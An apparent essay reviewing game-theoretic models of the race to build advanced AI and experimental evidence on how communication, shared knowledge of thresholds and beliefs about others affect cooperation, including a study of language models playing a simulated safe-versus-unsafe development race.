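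If each developer can still expect to do better by racing when the others hold back, developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and agreeing that they are in one won't end the race. If each can expect to do better by holding back too, they are in an assurance game, and confidence that the others will hold back might be enough to end it.

### A prize that outweighs the danger

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of the two countries will develop AGI first and get *A*, and the other will get *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control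 and war.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 per cent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the extra chance is worth 20. The table shows one country's average payoff when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 30.

| Choice | Cost 10, rival at baseline | Cost 10, rival accelerates | Cost 30, rival at baseline | Cost 30, rival accelerates |
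|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, a country prefers the baseline pace if its rival also keeps to it, so this is an assurance game. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than the cost *c*, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

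In the assurance game, the confidence each country needs in the other is 20/*c*, which is two-thirds when *c* is 30 and one-fifth when *c* is 100. A shared belief that the danger is greater raises *c*, so it can turn the game into an assurance game and then reduce the trust that game requires.

Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues consider both games possible. They expect countries to keep accelerating until common knowledge of the risks allows them to coordinate, and they stress verification because in either game a country will accelerate if it thinks its rival is doing so. Repetition helps less than in an ordinary repeated game because AGI arrives only once. In their repeated version, restraint can be the better strategy while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, if ordinary AI earns more at the baseline pace. As AGI gets closer, the one-off prize and the shared loss dominate again.

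*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also a RAND paper, begins with a bleaker prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time. In both RAND papers, escaping the race depends on how much the players fear a disaster that would hurt them all.

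People who favour racing think this fear is, or should be, too weak to matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a side only months behind on AGI could be left behind permanently, which would make any treaty unstable. In a 2026 social media post, Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. If one side secretly builds an AI that works as intended, he argued, the other has nothing to retaliate with. He therefore thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster was "well north of 50%". An August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes both men to answer them.

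### What is winning worth?

In the essay's model, a side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It gets *W* if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI, and −*W* if its rival does. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability *q*, both sides get −*D*.

A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only if *q* is less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a risk of 10 per cent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, it changes at 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

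The harm from losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, so Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind cannot by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean that each side needs more trust in the other before it will hold back. With a 20 per cent risk of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, each side must be 44 per cent sure that the other will hold back. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, each would have to be 62 per cent sure.

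The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more, and concludes that cooperation should be possible, judging by the companies' own views. But that follows only if they also think disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. A reader objected that someone who expects advanced AI to save him from dying of old age might value winning too much for that to hold. The author replied that few government leaders think this way, but conceded that heads of AI companies might.

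In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that they make winning much less attractive. Suppose superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That state's enemies would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever ran it might become too powerful for democracy to survive.

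A state must survive all three dangers to benefit from winning. Even with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each, it would succeed only about half the time. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Their argument is strongest against racing for military dominance. A company that only wants to sell better software than its rivals does not need a decisive advantage, and its lead gives foreign powers less reason to start a war.

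In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also questioned how decisive the winner's advantage would be. In their later paper with Rendall, they say that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly might empower a dictator at home.

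Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a disaster would have to be to change the game. In their model, a state that pauses runs no risk of losing control of its AI, while one that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk. A safe win is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster costs everyone *C*. Take two equally capable states, and suppose that one racing against a paused rival would win 82 per cent of the time. Their formulas then give these results:

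| Cost of disaster | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two boundaries would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. They would also fall if racing gave less of an advantage. For example, they would be 0.8 and 2.2 if a state that raced alone won only 68 per cent of the time.

A large gap in capability creates a different problem. Suppose the loss from a disaster is 2 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader now prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard prefers to race if the leader pauses, because racing cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62 per cent. A promise from the leader to pause would therefore not stop the laggard from racing.

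Roussel and colleagues argue that states act on the harm they expect from racing, and that they have come to expect more of it. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence is rather indirect. A poll finding that 61 per cent of Americans think AI threatens humanity does not show how a president would weigh that threat against American supremacy. More capable AI may also have made winning look more valuable. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter account by the same team for general readers, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

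### A safety threshold that moves

These models mostly offer a choice between racing and holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. As safety research and public institutions improve, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, more slowly than a racing firm's capability.

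There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters tend to happen, can rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety, but the calculations are simplest if it stays constant. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's grows.

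Suppose that future profits lose 10 per cent of their value for each year of waiting, and that each firm's profits grow by 5 per cent a year if both race. The safety threshold moves at half of full speed, so two firms that start level at the threshold can move along it together with no risk while their profits grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Pacing in this way is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 times current annual profits. If the firms race, their profits grow by the full 5 per cent, but the hazard *h* reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is therefore worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + *h*) times current annual profits, which equals the value of pacing when *h* is 0.025, or roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of disaster a year.

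Pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.025, but the race would not necessarily end there. Below that level, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either one can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, whatever the other does. Above it, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing is also one until the hazard reaches a second, higher cutoff.

The second cutoff depends on how each firm's capability affects the other's profits. Suppose that racing adds 10 per cent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 5 per cent a year from its rival's. A firm that slows to half speed alone gives up 5 percentage points of growth. If its rival slows too, it gets back 2.5 points. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile once the hazard reaches 0.025, but slowing alone is worthwhile only above 0.05. Even then, it is worthwhile only for the leading firm, because the hazard depends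 on the leader's capability.

| Hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 13.3 | Only racing |
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 13.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 13.3 | Only pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three such regions for plans that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold. The firms' beliefs about each other matter most in the middle region. At a hazard of 0.04, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. At 0.01, no amount of trust would make permanent pacing stable. At 0.06, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if it thought its rival would always race.

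In one numerical example from the middle region, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The firm's payoff is 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only 1.5 per cent, but it makes racing the better choice against such a rival. If the firm expected the rival to slow down once they were level, it would slow down too.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50 per cent, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.025 and 0.05 to 0.01 and 0.02. A hazard of 0.04 would then be in the region where only pacing survives.

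But firms may recognise the danger too late. If they are already above the threshold, the hazard continues even while they pause, because their existing AI is ahead of safety. When the hazard is 0.04, two firms that are level with each other and willing to pace will wait at most 3.2 years for safety to catch up. If catching up would take longer, they keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace if they had started at the threshold.

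The firms in this model care only about profits. If they also cared about the people a disaster would harm, they would be more willing to slow down. The model also assumes that the firms know the hazard and where the safety threshold is, which is much more than real developers know.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed delay before a firm's new capabilities become visible and begin to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

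In the example with cutoffs of 0.025 and 0.05, the longest delay that still allows pacing depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.026 | 6 months |
| 0.03 | 2.9 years |
| 0.04 | 11.3 years |

At 0.05 or above, pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. These delays are long because profits grow slowly in the example. If profits, discounting and the hazard all moved ten times as fast, the longest delays would be a tenth as long, or about 20 days in the first row. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside companies to reveal progress before release.

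Faster information can have the opposite effect when firms doubt that their rivals are rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. Each firm fears that the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops, and if the other does stop, the firm finds out only after a random delay.

In the main numerical example, disaster strikes after about a year of racing on average. If news takes two years to arrive on average, two sensible firms will race until disaster strikes whenever each is less than about 9 per cent sure that the other is sensible. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they might either stop at once or race until disaster. Above 17 per cent, the more they trust each other, the less likely they are to race until disaster. These thresholds are low because the danger is so extreme.

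Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is sensible. If a firm takes three years on average to learn that the other has stopped, they can stop together. If it takes one year, they cannot, because each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. If it takes six months, stopping becomes attractive again, because a sensible rival will soon notice and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent an agreement, even though a larger improvement would support one.

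### When the catastrophe cancels out

By contrast, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to race. Tan models two players who are almost able to deploy AGI. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player, and deployment costs 10. The AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 1,000.

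The player who deploys first can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The other can expect −200, because the disaster hurts it just as much. Deploying first is better by 70. If each player lost 10,000 in the disaster, the expected payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss from it. A worse disaster makes this region larger.

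The arithmetic is correct, but it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy first. It leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, which would give both players 0. Tan deliberately treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The shared loss also cancels out in the RAND table. If the rival is already accelerating, a country gains 20 by accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 10 or 30. The loss affects the choice only if the rival might hold back.

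We can add that possibility to Tan's example. If both players try to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, their average payoff is −165. If only one tries, it gets −130 and the other gets −200. If both hold back, they each get 0. This is an assurance game in which a player needs to be only about 21 per cent confident that the other will hold back to do better by holding back too, but Tan's players race because their confidence is zero.

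Zero confidence may be realistic in the last days before a rival deploys, but it is harder to justify years earlier. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution if it showed that a rival was far from ready. But near the end of the race, it might prompt a player that was about to lose to rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. If the shares were equal, neither player would gain by deploying first, so neither would need to trust the other to hold back. The loser would still have to trust the winner to share the prize.

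### Finding out which game it is

Asking developers whether they would like everyone to slow down does not show which game they are playing, because even players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well. It would be more revealing to ask whether they would keep their own companies paused if all the others had stopped and nobody could see theirs restart.

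To tell which game AI developers are playing, we would need to know how much racing alone improves a company's chance of winning, and how much better off the winner would be than the loser. We would also need to know how much racing adds to the risk of disaster, not just the total risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent partly on forecasts of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. But for someone who expects a 20 per cent risk at a careful pace and 22 per cent in a race, only the 2-percentage-point difference is a reason to slow down. We would also need to know how long cheating would stay hidden, and whether AI is already past the point where safety measures can keep up.

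Researchers can roughly measure some of the factors that determine which game AI developers are playing. Outside evaluators can compare a company's internal models with its public ones, and experiments might show how much safety work a faster schedule displaces. Weighing winning against disaster depends partly on values, so two well-informed people could still disagree about it. The estimates that matter most are those of the people who decide whether to race, and these people have reasons to keep their estimates private or misstate them.

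Developers may also disagree about who can be trusted to build AI safely. In Tan's example, suppose each player thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's only 75 per cent. At least one of them must be wrong, but each now expects a payoff of −250 if the other deploys first, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 120. In this case a worse disaster does affect the decision, because it gives both players more reason to hurry.

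Disagreement about the risk can also keep a race going, as in the first section, where only one of two rivals discovered a hazard. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the risks the same way, and Roussel and colleagues assume that a disaster would harm everyone equally. Both leave differing beliefs to future work.

In a hypothetical example using the payoffs from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, developers A and B both think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but A puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent. B expects 0.5 if only B races and 0 if neither does, so B will race whatever A does, and A will race in response. A values the race between them at −1.8 and B values it at −0.45. Both values are below 0, so both developers could honestly say they would rather neither of them raced.

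To get out, B would have to raise its estimate of the risk above 10 per cent. A can try to persuade B, but A would benefit if B stopped, so B has reason to suspect that A is exaggerating.

Suppose B changes its mind anyway, and privately comes to share A's estimate of 20 per cent. Each will now hold back only if it is at least 44 per cent sure that the other will too. If A thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that B has changed its mind, A will keep racing, and if B expects that, B will keep racing too.

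## Do people act differently when they talk or learn what others think?

In the race models above, a developer's decision often depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on real AI companies to see what would change that belief, or whether they would then act differently. But researchers have put thousands of volunteers into small artificial traps, where they let some talk to each other and told others exactly where disaster begins or what their neighbours privately think.

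### Talking before choosing

In laboratory experiments, people cooperate much more when they can talk first. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest was usually a poor guide to what people did. According to Ostrom's summary of his results, letting people talk face to face before a one-off decision raised the cooperation rate by more than 45 percentage points on average.

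Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. Communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, for which the equivalent percentage is about 68. Communication also made more difference in larger groups, though this doesn't mean that they cooperated more than small ones.

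A newer and much larger analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), covers 2,340 measurements of cooperation from six decades of experiments with 229,528 participants. Of the nine game features it examined, communication and sanctions (rewards or punishments) raised cooperation most. According to the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, where half the players would otherwise cooperate, communication is associated with a rise to about 70 per cent. Sanctions are associated with a rise to about 58 per cent among strangers and 63 per cent when the same people keep meeting. Communication also made more difference when the players' interests conflicted more sharply.

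Another meta-analysis, *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, estimates that rewards raise cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70. Both figures are below Balliet's for talk, even though the talk was not binding. The comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses cover different collections of experiments, and a laboratory fine is very different from a legal penalty.

This need not contradict the theory of cheap talk, in which promises are useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because experimenters control only the money. Someone who would feel guilty enough about exploiting a partner is really playing an assurance game, as in the first section when the payoff for racing alone fell from 5 to 3.

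Many people seem willing to contribute more when others do. In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would put into a common pot for each average amount the others might give. Half gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent contributed nothing, whatever the others gave.

Talking lets the conditional cooperators find one another. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed roughly 74 per cent of that increase, or about 41 points, to "type recognition", meaning that people assessed their particular partner and acted on that assessment. They also considered promises, which some people dislike breaking, and a reduced sense of distance between strangers. They did not test whether a better understanding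 of the dilemma explained any of the increase.

The same benefit would be hard to get between organisations. Two chief executives can assess each other over dinner, but each must still guess what the other's board, investors and successors will do. Online chat can work nearly as well as meeting in person, but exchanging only numbers, such as planned contributions, tends to achieve little.

### Knowing where disaster begins

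In other experiments, the players face a shared danger. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay a total of €120 into a fund, or its members risked losing everything they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

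The payoffs explain much of this. A player who pays a fair share keeps €20 if the group succeeds. In a group where nobody pays, a player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, but €36 when it is 10 per cent. Greater danger therefore made the groups more careful. But half the groups facing a 90 per cent risk still failed, even though everyone knew exactly what they had to do.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked what happens when people know that a disaster threatens but not what threshold triggers it. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, so even the cheaper chips returned less to their buyer than they cost. If the group bought fewer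 than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, the ten members can reach it by each buying 15 chips for a total of €6, and each finishes with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each finishes with €16. If the other nine have bought their 15, the tenth will spend €6 rather than lose €15. Buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because nobody can prevent the disaster alone. Knowing the threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which the players need only trust one another to do their part.

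Now suppose they know only that the threshold lies somewhere in a range, with every number equally likely. Contributing one more chip then has only a small chance of averting the disaster. The table shows what an expensive chip, which costs €1, is worth.

| Where the threshold lies | Chance that one more chip averts disaster | Worth to its buyer | Worth to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 150, with 149 bought | 100% | €15.05 | €150.50 |
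| 145 to 155 | 10% | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | 5% | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 100 to 200 | 1% | €0.20 | €2.00 |

The chip is worth its price to the group in every row, but to the buyer only in the first two. In the bottom row, nobody has a selfish reason to buy expensive chips. Cheap chips alone can't take the group past 100, so disaster is certain and nobody has a selfish reason to buy those either.

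The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Before buying, they could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, though neither was binding. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Those groups also set collective targets but didn't contribute enough to meet them.

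In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a sharp dividing line. Groups often coordinated when the range was narrower than this, but free riding was almost irresistible when it was wider. With the payoffs above, the line falls at a range about 16 chips wide. Research that narrows the uncertainty may therefore have no effect on behaviour for a long time and then change everybody's at once.

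This is discouraging for AI. Fudenberg and Koh's firms could pace themselves because they knew where the safety threshold was. Real developers are closer to the bottom row. They may all believe that a dangerous threshold lies ahead, and sign statements about it, while each can tell itself that its own next step is unlikely to cross it.

### A race for a prize of 100

Unlike the threshold experiments with students, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) put participants in a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants and asked them to imagine running rival companies competing for "technological supremacy".

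In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Players earned 1 point each for the round if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

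The danger fell only on the winner, or on both players if they tied. A player who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings. One who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and a nine-round race gives these expected winnings:

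| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At 10 per cent there was no trap, because both players did slightly better by being unsafe. At 60 per cent there was a trap, because two players who were always unsafe would more than double their winnings if both were safe, but neither could gain by switching alone. At 90 per cent a player had an odd way out: make a single safe move, lose the race by half a step and keep about 17 points that no setback could take away.

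Joint safety was also fragile. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race. At the 60 per cent maximum, that is worth about 103 points, compared with 59 for a tie. Any player who noticed this had to worry that the other had noticed it too.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they did not. A player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe moves either. People were more reckless in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later.

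The rival's last move did predict a player's choice. In the simpler of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The researchers looked for this link only after their predictions had failed, and it doesn't prove that one move caused the next. In an analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the link is weaker and falls just short of statistical significance.

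The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the one further behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just been unsafe were slightly less likely to be unsafe again if they were further behind.

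These players knew far more about their race than AI developers know about theirs. They had all read the same rules and passed a test on them, and after each round they could see both players' moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. More than half their choices were still unsafe, which shows that people can see a trap in full and stay in it. But the players couldn't talk, make promises or agree on penalties. The experiment also didn't compare informed players with uninformed ones, so it doesn't show how much the information helped.

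The wording may have mattered too. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. About two-thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", and about one-third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Describing a situation as a race for supremacy against a "competitor" is clearly more like calling it the "Wall Street Game".

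### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same two-player race with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but it hardly reacted to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

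Each model also kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while people varied widely. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk. In races with three to five players, it was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. This pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks.

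With prompts of that kind, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Models may also not follow the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. They did not give the seven main models this test.

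Cobben and colleagues come closer to testing awareness itself, because they varied how clearly a scenario described the game. When they added explicit payoffs to stories built on the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken, models chose the best outcome for the group about 11 percentage points less often. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models made the self-interested choice in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Removing the story also removes the people who would get hurt, so better understanding doesn't fully explain this result. Still, models cooperated less when the structure of the game was clearer.

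They also tested remedies by adding text that described messages, contracts or a mediator. A trusted mediator who made recommendations to both sides helped most, raising the share of choices that were best for the group by 31 percentage points. Messages and contracts backfired in Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash. Reassurance that a rival will hold back helps players who want to do the same, but it tempts those who want to take advantage. Models often drove straight on when told that the other driver would swerve, and crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

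### Learning what others think

The best-known field test of correcting beliefs about others took place in Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, who attended sessions with other men from their area. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

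The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned what the others thought, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who were not told. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home and about 6 per cent had been interviewed, compared with 6 per cent and about 1 per cent in the other group. The difference in employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

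This is unusually good evidence, because the experiment changed only what people believed about others and then followed their conduct for months. The theory of hidden preferences also gives most reason for hope in cases like this. The men feared disapproval that mostly did not exist, so learning the correct figure removed much of their reason not to act. None of them had to wait for his neighbours to act first. If a wife's new job had been bad for her husband unless all the other wives found work too, learning what other men thought would have made much less difference.

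People often make the same misjudgement about each other's views on climate change, where the cost of acting is real. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. But on average, people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give the 1 per cent. People underestimated this share in all 125 countries.

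People who expected more of others were also more willing to give. That fits conditional cooperation, but people may simply assume that others resemble them. Saying yes in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to giving. In an earlier experiment with about 8,000 Americans, the same four researchers told some participants how many others supported climate action, which modestly increased donations to a climate charity. A global agreement is much harder to achieve than a donation, because even if almost everybody knew the true figures, each country would still gain by leaving most of the emissions cuts to the rest.

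### Paying to be rid of something one uses

To study social media as a collective trap, Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2023).

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment the average user needs to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
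| What the average user would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The usual way of valuing a product uses only the top row, which suggests that users get a lot out of it. The bottom row shows that the average user would be happier if the product and everyone's accounts disappeared. Both can be true because a student who leaves alone misses what the others are doing. After counting the harm that other people's use does to someone who has left, the researchers estimate that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users are worse off because the product exists.

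These figures also mean that many users are better off with TikTok, so it isn't a collective trap in the strict sense of making everyone worse off. Most of these students might vote to close TikTok, but the vote would not be unanimous, and the losers would have a fair complaint.

The study measured the trap but did not test a way out of it. No one has shown that telling students these results would make them delete their accounts, and there is little reason to expect it. If a student learns that most of her friends would also love to be rid of Instagram, they are all still using it, and leaving alone would still make her worse off by the equivalent of $47. She needs a way to leave at the same time as they do. A pledge that takes effect once enough friends have signed would give her one, though they would have to keep to it even when they got bored.

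### From volunteers to companies and states

In these studies, learning about other people changed behaviour more reliably than learning about the trap. The Saudi husbands learned what their neighbours thought, and the participants who talked to each other learned whom they were dealing with. The race players understood their game very well but still mostly raced. Knowing about the danger also helped, but in the threshold experiments the knowledge had to be precise enough to show each person that their own contribution mattered.

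It is unclear whether these findings apply to companies spending billions, since the 100-point prize in the race experiment was worth £2. Small stakes may be less of a problem than they seem, at least within the range researchers have been able to afford. Jin and colleagues found no link between cooperation and whether an experiment paid its participants. Sally found that the size of the stakes did not affect people in the way self-interest would predict.

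The British television show *Golden Balls* gives some evidence of how people behave when more money is at stake. At the end of the show, two contestants talked face to face and then secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over £13,000. If one stole, the thief took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler reported in *Split or Steal?* (2012) that contestants chose to split about 53 per cent of the time, and did so less often when the jackpot was large than when it was a few hundred pounds. The researchers also found little sign that contestants cooperated more when they had reason to expect cooperation from their opponent, which is some evidence against the idea that people fail to cooperate because they lack trust. Playing in front of an audience of millions may also have affected their choices.

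A bigger worry is that companies and states may not behave like individuals. In 2003 Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups were generally more competitive. Group members can justify greed to one another as loyalty, and nobody has to feel personally responsible. If guilt turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game for two students, a committee with a duty to shareholders may still face a prisoner's dilemma. On the other hand, the heads of AI companies know each other, will meet again and have reputations to lose, while most laboratory subjects are strangers who part after half an hour.

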